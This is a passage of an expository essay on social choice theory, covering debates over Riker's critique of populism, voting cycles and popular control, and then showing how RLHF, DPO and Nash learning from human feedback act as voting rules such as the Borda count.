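Nicholas Miller, who introduced the uncovered set, argued in 1983 that cycles could be good for democracy. He started from the pluralist theory that democracies are more stable when people's loyalties cut across one another, as when someone belongs to both an environmental group and a party that often opposes it. Such people tend to have more moderate views, may need today's opponents as allies on another issue, and seldom lose on everything.

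Miller added that varied preferences make cycles more likely, so the losers on an issue can hope to win on the same issue later. People who expect another chance have more reason to accept defeat. By contrast, if the same 60 out of 100 voters agree about everything, there are no cycles, but the other 40 lose every majority vote and have much more to fear from majority rule.

Mackie thinks Miller wants two incompatible things. If cycles can take policy anywhere, any minority can eventually win, but so can extreme policies that most people oppose, which would give people less reason to support the system. If strategic voters keep policy near the centre, as Miller suggested, that danger is much smaller, but an extreme minority has little hope of getting what it wants.

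Coalitions can also change without a cycle. Five voters placed like the five dots on a die always choose the central policy, but the middle voter can form a majority with any two of the other four, which makes six possible coalitions. A voter at a corner can therefore sometimes be on the winning side, even though the policy stays the same.

Miller's argument also depends on policies changing over time. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, points out that a cycle in people's preferences does not imply that a group will keep moving from one policy to another. Someone has to propose the option that beats the current one. If only the chair can make proposals, a cycle may give the losers no protection.

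### What a result can reveal

Among the 55 voters, A has the most first places, and E beats every other option in head-to-head votes. These facts conflict only if someone interprets the first as "the people want A" and the second as "the people want E". This is consistent with the weak form of populism that Dowding describes, in which a result is one of several representations of the voters' preferences.

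The representation is accurate only if the ballots are accurate. Dowding thinks that, in one sense, nearly everyone votes tactically, because the person we would most like to elect is seldom on the ballot and we vote for the best of the candidates who have a chance. If "true preferences" means a ranking of every possible government, Riker is right that elections do not reveal them.

But Dowding suspects that Riker would gain little by winning this point, especially if people use it to argue that markets are better than votes. When somebody buys beer, we learn that they prefer it to champagne given the prices and their budget, but not that they like beer more. Bargaining hides preferences too. Suppose a seller asks £320,000 for a house but would accept £280,000, a buyer offers £260,000 but would pay £300,000, and they agree on £290,000. Both have misrepresented their limits, but we still learn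 something from the price about what each was willing to do. Dowding thinks we should interpret elections in the same way, by taking account of the choices and information that people had.

Riker replies that we cannot know whether a result was manipulated. Dowding says that Riker sometimes moves from "we cannot always be sure" to "we can never be sure", and compares this to a husband who misses one remark and concludes that he can never know what his wife has just said. Mackie similarly argues that even if manipulation could go undetected in any single election, it does not follow that it could go undetected in all of them together. Dowding does not think Riker's main argument depends on this mistake. He takes that argument to be that voting cannot reveal what the public truly wants, which leaves open how much it can reveal about the choices people were given.

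### Does voting officials out protect anyone?

Riker still needs votes to carry some information, because he relies on elections to restrain officials. Mackie argues that if Riker's case against populism were correct, his liberalism would fail too, since voters would be removing officials at random.

Dowding answers that Riker needs only a correlation between how officials behave and whether they keep their jobs. Suppose an honest official has a 60 per cent chance of re-election and a corrupt one has a 50 per cent chance. If another term is worth £1 million to an official, the extra 10 percentage points are worth £100,000, so a smaller bribe is not worth taking. Many honest officials would still lose and many corrupt ones would win. If a coin toss decided every election, honesty would not improve an official's chances, so any bribe would be worth taking.

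Mackie takes any such correlation to support the populist interpretation of voting, and illustrates the argument with machines that tell real coins from fake ones. Dowding does not see why, since both interpretations concern the same elections. Dowding seems right that the correlation does not establish the populist interpretation, because voters might reliably punish theft without having any collective view about taxes.

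However, the correlation does limit what Riker can say against populists. He can argue that elections restrain officials even though nobody can be sure a particular official deserved to lose. A populist can likewise argue that elections are evidence of what people want even though nobody can be sure a particular result is accurate. Uncertainty about individual cases cannot by itself defeat the populist's argument unless it also defeats Riker's. To reject only the populist's, Riker would have to show that votes are much better evidence about officials' conduct than about policy.

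That may sometimes be true, particularly when there are cycles. Ingham imagines citizens divided over a war:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Escalate | End the war | Continue as now |
| Doves | End the war | Continue as now | Escalate |
| Centrists | Continue as now | Escalate | End the war |

If any two of the three groups make a majority, a challenger can always find a policy that beats the government's. A government that expects to lose whatever it does about the war has little electoral reason to choose one policy over another. But if all three groups dislike bribery, an honest government may still do better at the polls than a corrupt one. Elections could therefore restrain corruption even when they do little to guide policy on the war.

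Radcliff (1993), in *Liberalism, Populism, and Collective Choice*, objects that Riker's defence of liberalism depends on the hope that cycles are uncommon, while his case against populism is stronger if they are common. Radcliff's own solution is that the assumptions of a properly understood liberal model rule out cycles. Mackie also argues that Riker cannot justify his liberalism without appealing to a public good or a will of the people, ideas that Riker wanted to reject. Riker could perhaps avoid this by saying that imprisoning critics is oppressive whatever the public thinks. But public opinion would still matter in practice, because voters will prevent such imprisonment only if enough of them object to it.

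Ingham goes further and argues that the paradoxes are a greater problem for Riker's limited form of democracy than for direct democracy. We expect a representative government to respond to majorities. Spain, for instance, supported the invasion of Iraq although a large majority of its citizens opposed it, and this looks like a failure. But it is hard to say what a responsive government should do when every policy loses to another. Ingham says that any complete answer must accept at least one of three faults:

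- The government treats citizens unequally.
- It sometimes chooses a policy although everybody prefers a particular alternative.
- It sometimes switches from one policy to another after more people have come to prefer the first.

Citizens who decide policy themselves, in assemblies or referendums, can control it without first settling what their collective will is. This is an advantage over a system in which they can only remove officials. But somebody still has to write the question and decide which proposals people vote on, so the problem of the agenda remains.

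### Testing the charge on a real election

Mary Peltola won Alaska's 2022 special election, although Nick Begich would have beaten her head-to-head. The result was arbitrary in the limited sense that the voters' preferences alone did not determine the winner, so the choice between the two candidates depended on the voting rule.

Peltola's win was still closely related to what voters wanted. She had the most first-choice votes and beat Sarah Palin in the final count. To show that a result has no connection with voters' preferences, a critic would need evidence of more than its dependence on the voting rule, such as widespread insincere voting or an agenda that nobody else could challenge.

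Also, no one chose the rule to defeat Begich. Alaskans adopted instant runoff by referendum in 2020, and the special election took place only because the state's congressman, Don Young, died in 2022. Begich's supporters therefore have a good reason to accept the result, though Peltola could not truthfully claim that a majority preferred her to every rival. If officials had chosen instant runoff after seeing the ballots, Peltola would still have won, but the officials would have been choosing the winner.

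## Does the argument against a popular will need cycles to happen?

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections that Todd and Volić examined lacked a Condorcet winner. Such evidence that cycles are rare is a good reply to critics who predict that majorities will keep overturning each other's decisions. But in 2018 Ingham argued that it does not protect a central populist principle about what makes an election outcome legitimate. A principle can be wrong even if the case that refutes it never happens. For example, someone who says that lying is always wrong has to say what we should tell a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, even if this rarely happens.

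Dowding made a related complaint about Mackie's book in 2006. He found it powerful against Riker's empirical claims but less convincing about why Riker might be wrong in theory.

### A fair election with no legitimate outcome

The populist principle is that an election outcome is legitimate only if it expresses the will of the people. Ingham restates this as the condition that an outcome is legitimate only if the people prefer no other feasible outcome. The principle must cover imaginary elections as well as real ones, because a populist who thinks A's victory was legitimate also has a view about what would have followed if the people had preferred B.

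The simplest definition is that the people prefer one outcome to another when a majority does. Ingham tests the principle under this definition with an imaginary election in which all eligible voters take part and nobody commits fraud. The candidates are honest and hold decent views. The voters are well informed, discuss the issues seriously and vote sincerely, and no social or economic inequalities cast doubt on the result. The Borda count elects B, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

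The 39 voters (13 ABC, 14 BCA and 12 CAB) fit this description. B's victory is illegitimate under the principle because a majority prefers A. Electing A or C instead would not help, because one majority prefers C to A and another prefers B to C. Changing the voting rule makes no difference, since whoever wins, a majority prefers another candidate.

Ingham finds this implausible. If no outcome of an election could be legitimate, somebody must have behaved badly or some institution must be at fault, and in this election neither is true. He concludes that our judgements about legitimacy depend on how people and institutions behave, not on whether the outcome expresses a popular will.

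A fair election without a cycle would be a weaker counterexample. In Alaska's 2022 special election, a majority preferred Nick Begich to the winner, Mary Peltola, so her victory also violates the principle. But a populist could accept this and recommend a rule that would have elected Begich. When there is a cycle, no rule would help, because a majority prefers another candidate to whoever wins.

Ingham's thought experiment only partly helps Riker. It counts against the populist principle, but it also counts against the complaint that nobody can justify an outcome that the voters' preferences do not single out. The argument relies on our judging that B's victory could be legitimate even though a majority preferred A, and anyone who agrees must think that a fair procedure can justify such an outcome.

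### Can a populist set the case aside?

Philosophers often test principles with improbable cases. Ingham mentions the economist Joseph Schumpeter's example of a country that votes to persecute Christians, burn witches and slaughter Jews. Schumpeter used it to argue that democratic results don't always deserve respect, and his argument is just as strong if such votes are unlikely.

Some imaginary cases are so strange that we should not trust our reactions to them. In Ingham's example, from a debate about self-ownership, a philosopher asks us to imagine people born with two hundred arms and legs. A cycle is much easier to imagine. If A is on the left, B is a moderate and C is on the right, the only unusual voters in the cycle are those who rank C first and B last. Surveys find real people with such preferences, though not enough to produce a cycle. Ingham thinks that an electorate in which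 a third of voters have these preferences is no harder to imagine than one in which everybody is honest and well informed.

A populist might instead say that the principle applies only in realistic conditions. Ingham replies that disagreement makes democracy necessary, so it would be odd if a principle of democratic legitimacy stopped applying because people disagreed in an unusual pattern. He adds that, with only a few candidates, a large electorate probably contains at least one voter with each possible ranking. Discussion could then turn the actual profile into any other by changing how many people hold each ranking. If the principle applies before the discussion, it should also apply afterwards.

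This is Ingham's case for testing the principle on an unrestricted domain. The argument does not depend on how likely any profile is, but it does not show that every use of Arrow's theorem needs an unrestricted domain.

### Other definitions of the popular will

A populist could reject the definition that the people prefer whatever a majority prefers, and Arrow's theorem then becomes useful. Ingham treats the theorem as a purely formal result, so he thinks objecting to its unrestricted domain is like objecting that Pythagoras's theorem assumes right-angled triangles. People can still dispute whether the theorem fits a particular subject. Scholars have applied it to measures of poverty and the choice between scientific theories, as well as to voting.

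Ingham applies it to definitions of the popular will, which he separates from voting rules. "The rule ranked the left-wing party first" is a different claim from "the people prefer the left-wing party". Many democrats accept claims of the first kind but think there is no popular will, while some populist politicians say they know the people's will even after losing an election.

Arrow's conditions then become tests of a definition of what the people prefer. If every citizen prefers x to y, the people should too. No single citizen's preferences should determine what the people want. Whether the people prefer x to y should depend only on how citizens compare those two. Arrow's theorem implies that any definition that meets these conditions for every possible combination of citizens' preferences will sometimes give the people intransitive preferences. This does not yet refute the populist principle,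 which requires only that there be some option the people consider no worse than any other.

Ingham therefore turns to related results about cycles. Suppose a definition of the popular will treats all citizens alike and all options alike, and that extra support never hurts an option. Suppose also that if a group's agreement is enough to settle what the people prefer, it is enough whatever everyone else thinks. Then the people prefer x to y whenever at least some fixed number of citizens do. As an earlier section explained, any such threshold short of unanimity allows a cycle once there are enough options.

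For example, if the 40 voters whose three-quarters majorities formed a cycle among four options hold a perfectly fair election, every outcome is again illegitimate under the populist principle. Adding candidates need not change this, because the voters could rank all the new ones below the original four.

Requiring unanimity would prevent cycles, but the principle would then exclude very little. A candidate whom 99 per cent of voters rank last would still satisfy it if the remaining 1 per cent ranked that candidate first.

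The Borda count is a better way to avoid the argument's conclusion. It always produces a ranking, so there is always an option that the people consider best, which for the 39 voters is B. But it violates independence, so the people can switch from preferring B to preferring A although no citizen has changed their mind about those two. Ingham asks whether the Borda count still clarifies the ordinary idea of what the people want, or whether calling its result the popular will would be "false advertising".

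Mackie thinks nobody has adequately justified independence in the abstract. Ingham would agree that we have to judge it separately for each use, but some of Mackie's objections are about which information a voting rule should take into account. They do not settle what it means to say that the people prefer B to A. A supporter of the Borda count could answer that where citizens rank C is evidence of how strongly they prefer B to A. That is reasonable, but it suggests that the popular will depends on strength of preference, which rankings measure only roughly.

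### A popular will that depends on more than rankings

Ingham assumes that citizens' rankings determine the popular will, and acknowledges that people who reject this assumption need not accept the rest of his argument. One could instead say that the people prefer A to B when citizens' total strength of preference is greater for A. Because these totals are numbers, the resulting preferences cannot form a cycle, and unlike with the Borda count, comparing A with B requires no information about C. But this definition works only if we can compare the strength of different people's preferences.

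Other populists treat votes as judgements about the common good. Ingham replies that majorities could still judge that A serves the common good better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. This is a good reply to anyone who defines the people's will by what majorities judge. It is less effective against Joshua Cohen, who treats votes as fallible evidence of a common good that exists independently of them. On his view, one of the three candidates may still serve the common good best, even if nobody can tell which from the ballots.

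### Could the people be indifferent or have no will?

Perhaps a cycle among A, B and C means that the people are indifferent among them, so that any of them would be a legitimate winner. But it is hard to say when the people are indifferent. Suppose they are indifferent among all the options in any cycle, and everyone ranks a new option D immediately below A. Then A beats D, D beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the people would be indifferent between A and D, even though every citizen prefers A.

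Miller's idea of covering gives a better definition, but it also violates independence. On this definition, the people prefer one option to another only if the first beats both the second and everything that the second beats. They then prefer A to D and are indifferent among A, B and C. A beats B by 25 to 14, and the people count as indifferent between them only because of C. If everyone moved C to the bottom of their ranking, the people would prefer A to B.

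*The Condorcet set* develops a similar reply to Riker, who called majority rule "theoretically confused". It argues that several consistent views can count as majoritarian. A view qualifies unless some other consistent view has more support wherever the two differ. For the 39 voters, only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB qualify. This gives majority rule a coherent meaning, but a populist who speaks of *the* will of the people still has to choose among three rankings with different winners. With D on the ballot, the ranking DBCA also qualifies, although everyone prefers A to D.

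It may be more natural to say that the people have no will when there is a cycle, just as a deadlocked committee has no opinion. Ingham answers that no outcome would then express the people's will, so every outcome would still be illegitimate under the principle.

A populist could avoid this by weakening the principle so that an outcome must express the people's will only if they have one, and a fair procedure is enough otherwise. The thought experiment does not refute this version. The evidence that cycles are rare in elections also becomes relevant again, because it means the popular will would still matter in nearly all of them. But the populist has now accepted that an election can be legitimate without expressing a popular will. It is then hard to explain why a fair procedure is enough to justify B's victory but not Peltola's.

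### When the frequency of cycles matters

Ingham accepts that how often cycles occur matters if the worry is about what voting does in practice. We should worry less about majorities repeatedly replacing one policy with another if cycles are rare, or if legislatures have committees and other rules that keep decisions stable.

It also matters whether we are counting cycles in majority preferences or cycles in decisions. Mackie cites experiments in which committees reached stable decisions as evidence against the chaos theorems. Ingham (2013) replies that the researchers had deliberately given the participants preferences under which every option would lose a majority vote to some other option. The experiments therefore show that groups can settle on a decision when majority preferences form a cycle, but they do not suggest that such preferences are rare. This is reassuring about instability,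 but it does not help the populist principle, because a majority would still have preferred something other than what the committee chose.

The election data are also less reassuring about budgets. Suppose legislators divide money among three services and each of them likes compromises, in the sense that if they like one division at least as much as another, they prefer a mixture of the two to the second. Ingham explains that even with such preferences there is almost never a Condorcet winner, just as there was none when Ann, Ben and Cara voted on schools and roads.

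### Control by several majorities

Riker argued that even if elections need not express a popular will, they give citizens control by letting them remove officials. Ingham's 2013 paper describes a country where this power achieves nothing. Anyone may run for office, but only members of a privileged class do, and they all want the same policies, so voters can only replace one official with another who will do the same things. *Representative Democracy and Social Equality* (Ingham 2021) gives the harsher example of a slave who may choose a new master from a list in the old master's will but is no freer for having that choice.

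In 2013 Ingham thought it would be difficult to explain how citizens control their representatives without some idea of what the people want. His later work tries to explain it without one. In *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, Ingham (2016) considers an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank. The autocrat has no opinion about most monetary decisions, but he has control because the banker, to avoid dismissal, would adopt any policy he did want. A rider who lets a horse wander has control in the same way, provided the horse would turn if the rider wanted it to. People can therefore have control without already having a will, because control depends on what would happen if they had one.

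Ingham (2019), in *Rule by Multiple Majorities*, argues that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time, even if there is no single popular will. In the example of the 39 voters, suppose a government would adopt any option that was the favourite of a majority. It would choose A if the 25 ABC and CAB voters all came to like A best, and C if the 26 BCA and CAB voters all came to like C best. Both statements can be true because they describe different situations. The two majorities could never have different favourites at the same time, because they share 12 voters, and any two majorities of the 39 must share at least one.

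At present no option is the favourite of a majority, so the government could choose A, B or C without taking this kind of control away from anyone. *Social Choice and Popular Control* (Ingham 2016) also presents a model in which officials only redistribute money. Every policy in the model loses to another, but majorities still control the officials.

This is a good reply to the claim that cycles make popular control impossible. But it leaves open which option the government should choose when there is a cycle, and it allows majority control to coexist with serious injustice. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny 2023) describes a place where 2,000,001 white voters repeatedly vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters vote against it. If 500,001 of the white voters joined the black voters, they would form a majority and could end white supremacy. Every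 black voter therefore belongs to many possible majorities that have control, but none of those majorities ever forms. Ingham and Kolodny also doubt that each white voter has more power than each black voter, since no single voter could change the result.

Electoral districts can also keep a majority from getting what it wants, even when its members agree. In *Which Majority Should Rule?*, Wodak (2024) imagines 55 voters in five equal districts. The Blue party wins all 22 votes in two districts but loses each of the other three by 6 to 5. Blue gets 37 votes to Red's 18, but Red wins the election because it wins three of the five districts. Wodak notes that Ingham's book mentions ambiguities about what counts as "the majority" only in passing, though they matter in cases like this one. Wodak adds that even a majority that decides an election may not control how it is governed, since other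 people may choose the options beforehand and carry out the policy afterwards.

Ingham regards popular control as a realistic ideal. Lovett (2021), in *Must Egalitarians Condemn Representative Democracy?*, agrees that such control would make it acceptable for representatives to have more power than other citizens, but argues that popular control is loose in the United States. Ingham's idea may still be coherent, but we need evidence about how a government responds to its citizens before we can say that they control it.

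## Which voting rule is applied when an AI model is trained on people's judgements?

Companies that train AI models also collect preferences from many people and combine them into a single result. When the people disagree, this step amounts to a vote, though the companies usually treat it as statistics. The details of the training determine which voting rule is applied.

### From comparisons to scores

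A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. Developers then often improve its answers by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research that treats this method as a form of collective choice. It has three stages:

1. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons from many annotators.
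2. Developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score. They usually use the Bradley–Terry formula. If two responses have scores r(y) and r(z), the formula predicts that an annotator will prefer y with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The fitted scores are the ones that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.
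3. Developers train the model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

The formula assumes that each response has one true quality and that annotators disagree only because they make random errors. That is reasonable for checking arithmetic, but people can disagree because they need different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model is trained without data on who made each comparison, so it learns to rate information about the grant as unhelpful. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

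### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this kind of training ranks responses by the Borda count. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a version that allows some responses to appear more often than others. They define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn response. With full rankings and even sampling, this score ranks the responses in the same order as the usual Borda points.

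The proof is short. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and let σ(r(y) − r(z)) be the share that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Fitting the scores means minimising a loss, which is larger when the scores make the actual choices less probable. If we change r(y) slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to

the average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

This must be zero at the minimum, so the average of P(y, z), which is the Borda score of y, equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)). The second average depends on y only through r(y) and rises with r(y). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

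Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. They credit Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues with stating the link to Borda in its present form in 2009.

### One set of judgements, two winners

Suppose five annotators rank three responses. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both B and C by 3 to 2, but B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same rankings, with colours as the options, to argue that standard training can go against the majority.

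If all pairs appear equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They match the annotators' judgements on average but not pair by pair:

| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The two figures for A's comparisons add up to 120 per cent in both columns, as the theorem requires. But the reward model wrongly predicts that most annotators will prefer B to A.

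Developers can change which option wins without changing anyone's judgement. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects first reduce each comparison to its majority label and discard the minority's view as noise. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise votes they win. A wins two of these votes, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

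Another way is to keep all the labels but change how often each response appears. The table gives the resulting Borda scores, counting a response drawn against itself as a tie:

| Comparisons used for training | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, each response equally often | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.300 | B |
| Majority labels only, each response equally often | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.167 | A |
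| All labels, with C a tenth of the time and A and B equally often | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.230 | A |

B's advantage comes from its unanimous win over C, so B wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn, and A wins if C makes up less. That share may depend only on how often a model happens to generate C.

As Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out, A would also win if C were absent, so this kind of training fails Arrow's independence condition. Whether that is a fault is part of the older dispute about the Borda count. But someone who supports the Borda count in elections could still object to this version, because some responses can count many times more than others, whereas each candidate in an election appears on the ballot once.

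Annotators could also manipulate the result, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the three who prefer A report the ranking A, C, B, then A gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4. To do this, they would need some idea of what the other annotators think and a reason to care which response the model learns to give.

The theorem describes an ideal case, but real datasets contain only a few comparisons for each prompt, so a reward model must estimate most scores from patterns across other prompts and responses. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), Dai and Fleisig had already warned that differences between voting and this kind of training affect how far results about one apply to the other. Later work has studied some of these differences in detail.

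### Near-duplicate responses

A language model's responses often include paraphrases of the same answer. Suppose the five annotators' options are A, B, C and three paraphrases of B. The annotators treat each paraphrase just like B, and split evenly when they compare one version of B with another. If all six responses appear equally often, A now beats B by 0.583 to 0.567. The extra copies of B make B lose because they reduce C from a third of the responses to a sixth.

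In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang define a condition that rules this out. Roughly, if we add a response almost identical to an existing one, the two should get almost the same score, and no other score should change much. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit fails this condition.

The proposed remedy is to give less weight to responses with close neighbours. Every possible response is a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. Each sampled response gets a weight equal to the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other sampled response. B's original share is then split between B and its paraphrases, so adding more paraphrases makes almost no difference. The guarantee also requires that annotators' preferences change only gradually from one point to the next.

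This makes the scores stable, but it does not settle whether A or B should win. A wins if C occupies less than a fifth of the space, and B wins if C occupies more. Developers have to choose how to measure similarity, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on this choice. A polite refusal and a rude one might be nearly the same under one measure and far apart under another.

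Reward models face a related problem even without reweighting. They usually convert each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate the score from it, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, therefore argue that the embedding helps determine what the options are. With the five annotators and even sampling, if B and C have the same embedding, A comes first, because it wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with them. If A and C have the same embedding instead, B comes first, because it wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with them.

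Dong and colleagues show that a more detailed embedding loses less information about the annotators' preferences, but can also reveal conflicts, such as cycles, that no set of scores can fit. In their experiments, which included data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an embedding of intermediate size often gave the best overall fit.

### Unanimous preferences

An unrestricted fit never reverses a unanimous preference, because the Borda count never does. But real reward models calculate every score with the same formula, so they cannot adjust one score without affecting others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, the response that every annotator prefers can score lower than the alternative. This holds for the Bradley–Terry fit and a wide range of similar methods.

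*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens with a small example. In a version of it with numbers, one annotator judges three responses by two features and gives the first feature half as much weight as the second. The reward model has its own two weights, which can take any values whose squares add up to 1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to the annotator | Fitted score |
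|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotator prefers X to Y and Y to Z. The best-fitting weights are about 1.00 for the first feature and 0.06 for the second, which put Y below Z. The reward model could have ranked all three correctly by weighting the features as the annotator does. But X differs greatly from Y and Z on the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight on that feature makes the choices of X over Y and X over Z much more probable. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order makes the fit only slightly worse.

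With several annotators, this can happen without any explicit limit on the weights. When annotators disagree about two responses, a large gap between the scores fits badly with the choices of those who prefer the lower-scored response. Disagreement therefore keeps the weights small, much as the limit does in the example.

More flexible formulas do not remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters stay within suitable bounds. They construct a new set of responses for each degree or width. Their example for polynomials of degree 2 needs eight responses, and higher degrees need more. A flexible enough model could rank any one of these sets correctly, but it would fail on another. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the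 same is true of transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. The theorems do not establish how often large reward models reverse a unanimous preference.

Many annotators will rarely all agree, so unanimity may matter little when they are the voters. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where such principles guide the comparisons. If the voting rule then fails unanimity, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could get the higher score.

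One remedy is to change the comparisons. For scores that are weighted sums, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds if the differences within pairs are all the same size and spread evenly over every direction of the feature space, provided that at least two voters differ. Developers can rescale the differences fairly easily, but they may have to reweight the data or collect more to cover all directions evenly. Even then, the scores can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy are not sure that this is a defect, because a group split 51 to 49 may prefer a compromise to a rule that gives the 51 everything.

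Another remedy is to change the fitting method. Ge and colleagues adapted a voting rule that guarantees unanimity for weighted sums. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the standard fit, on both artificial and real data.

### The model that training starts from

Even if the reward model puts B first, the trained model may still give A more often. Under ideal conditions, Halpern and colleagues explain, its probability of giving a response is proportional to

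(probability before training) × e^(β × score),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives A twice as often as B. B's score is higher by about 0.31, so with β = 1 the trained model still gives A about one and a half times as often as B. With β = 10 it gives B more than ten times as often as A.

*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats the starting model as part of the voting rule. It covers two training methods that skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the model's probabilities to the comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a model so that annotators prefer its responses to those of any rival model as often as possible. Without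 a penalty for moving away from the starting model, NLHF produces a maximal lottery, a random choice that no other choice beats on average.

The researchers tested both methods on CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which groups averaging about 17 people ranked four responses to each of 1,399 prompts. DPO can lower a response's probability when a new voter ranks that response first. The Borda count never penalises a response in this way, although DPO is often described as a form of it. In one case, adding such a voter cut the response's probability from 0.87 to 0.27. The new ballot also ranked the other three responses, and it raised a rival's fitted strength by proportionally more. This small change had a large effect because DPO, at its usual setting, raises these strengths to the tenth power, and because the starting model had given the responses extremely unequal probabilities. When the starting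 probabilities were equal, the researchers found only negligible cases of this kind.

The researchers looked for these failures in profiles where adding or removing one such voter could change a probability by at least 0.01. At DPO's usual setting, about 14 to 20 per cent of these profiles contained a case in which ranking a response first made it less likely, or ranking it last made it more likely. But most CoVal profiles were not that sensitive to a single voter, and a typical failure changed a probability by only 0.05 to 0.1.

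Nash learning has a different fault. When a person moves a response up their ranking, the model can become less likely to give it. In one CoVal case, the response's probability fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Holliday and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is below a certain threshold, but the researchers who introduced Nash learning reported results with a penalty far below it.

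The order of training can matter even more. Developers often train a model in stages, using different data in each. Holliday and colleagues split the people who had ranked one set of responses into two groups and calculated the result of Nash learning on one group after the other. Nearly all the probability went to one response in one order and to a different response in the opposite order. A developer who chooses the order has a power like that of a chair who sets the agenda. At least 18 to 21 per cent of profiles could be split so that the order changed the result noticeably, and typically at least 0.35 of the probability moved between responses. In this analysis, the order makes no difference under DPO, because training on each group multiplies the probabilities by factors that do not depend on earlier training.

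## Do voting paradoxes make the values of an AI model arbitrary?

If the details of training can change which response a model learns to prefer, the model's values may look arbitrary. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, made an early version of this argument using Arrow's theorem. The theorem implies that any method that always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence must give all the power to one annotator. Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training a model while treating annotators equally.

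To show that the choice of rule matters, Mishra splits annotators 30, 45 and 25 per cent among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. Plurality elects B, while instant runoff elects A. Two companies could therefore hire annotators with identical preferences and still produce models that behave differently, because they used different voting rules.

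Mishra is right about the two companies, but a rule can be fair without being unique. Standard training roughly follows the Borda count, which treats annotators equally but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. As with elections, Arrow's theorem supports only the complaint that every such rule has some fault.

The theorem also assumes that each voter ranks every option on a fixed list. But annotators usually compare two responses at a time, and the list of possible responses isn't fixed, because a language model can always write another.

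### Do cycles become certain?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a reward model can agree with every majority preference only when those preferences contain no cycle. With a cycle, A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. The paper also proves that a cycle becomes almost certain as the problem grows.

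What grows is the number of responses. The number of annotators can stay fixed at any number from three up. (Dong and colleagues describe the theorem as being about a growing pool of annotators, which is a misreading.)

The theorem also assumes that annotators draw their rankings at random. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. The more general version uses the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed limits, so as the number of responses increases, more of them must have nearly equal weights. Chance can then easily turn some of these near-ties into a cycle.

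Adding annotators can also make a cycle less likely. Suppose A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. Three annotators produce a cycle about 2.5 per cent of the time. With 101 annotators, the chance is below 0.1 per cent, because the majorities almost always follow the weights.

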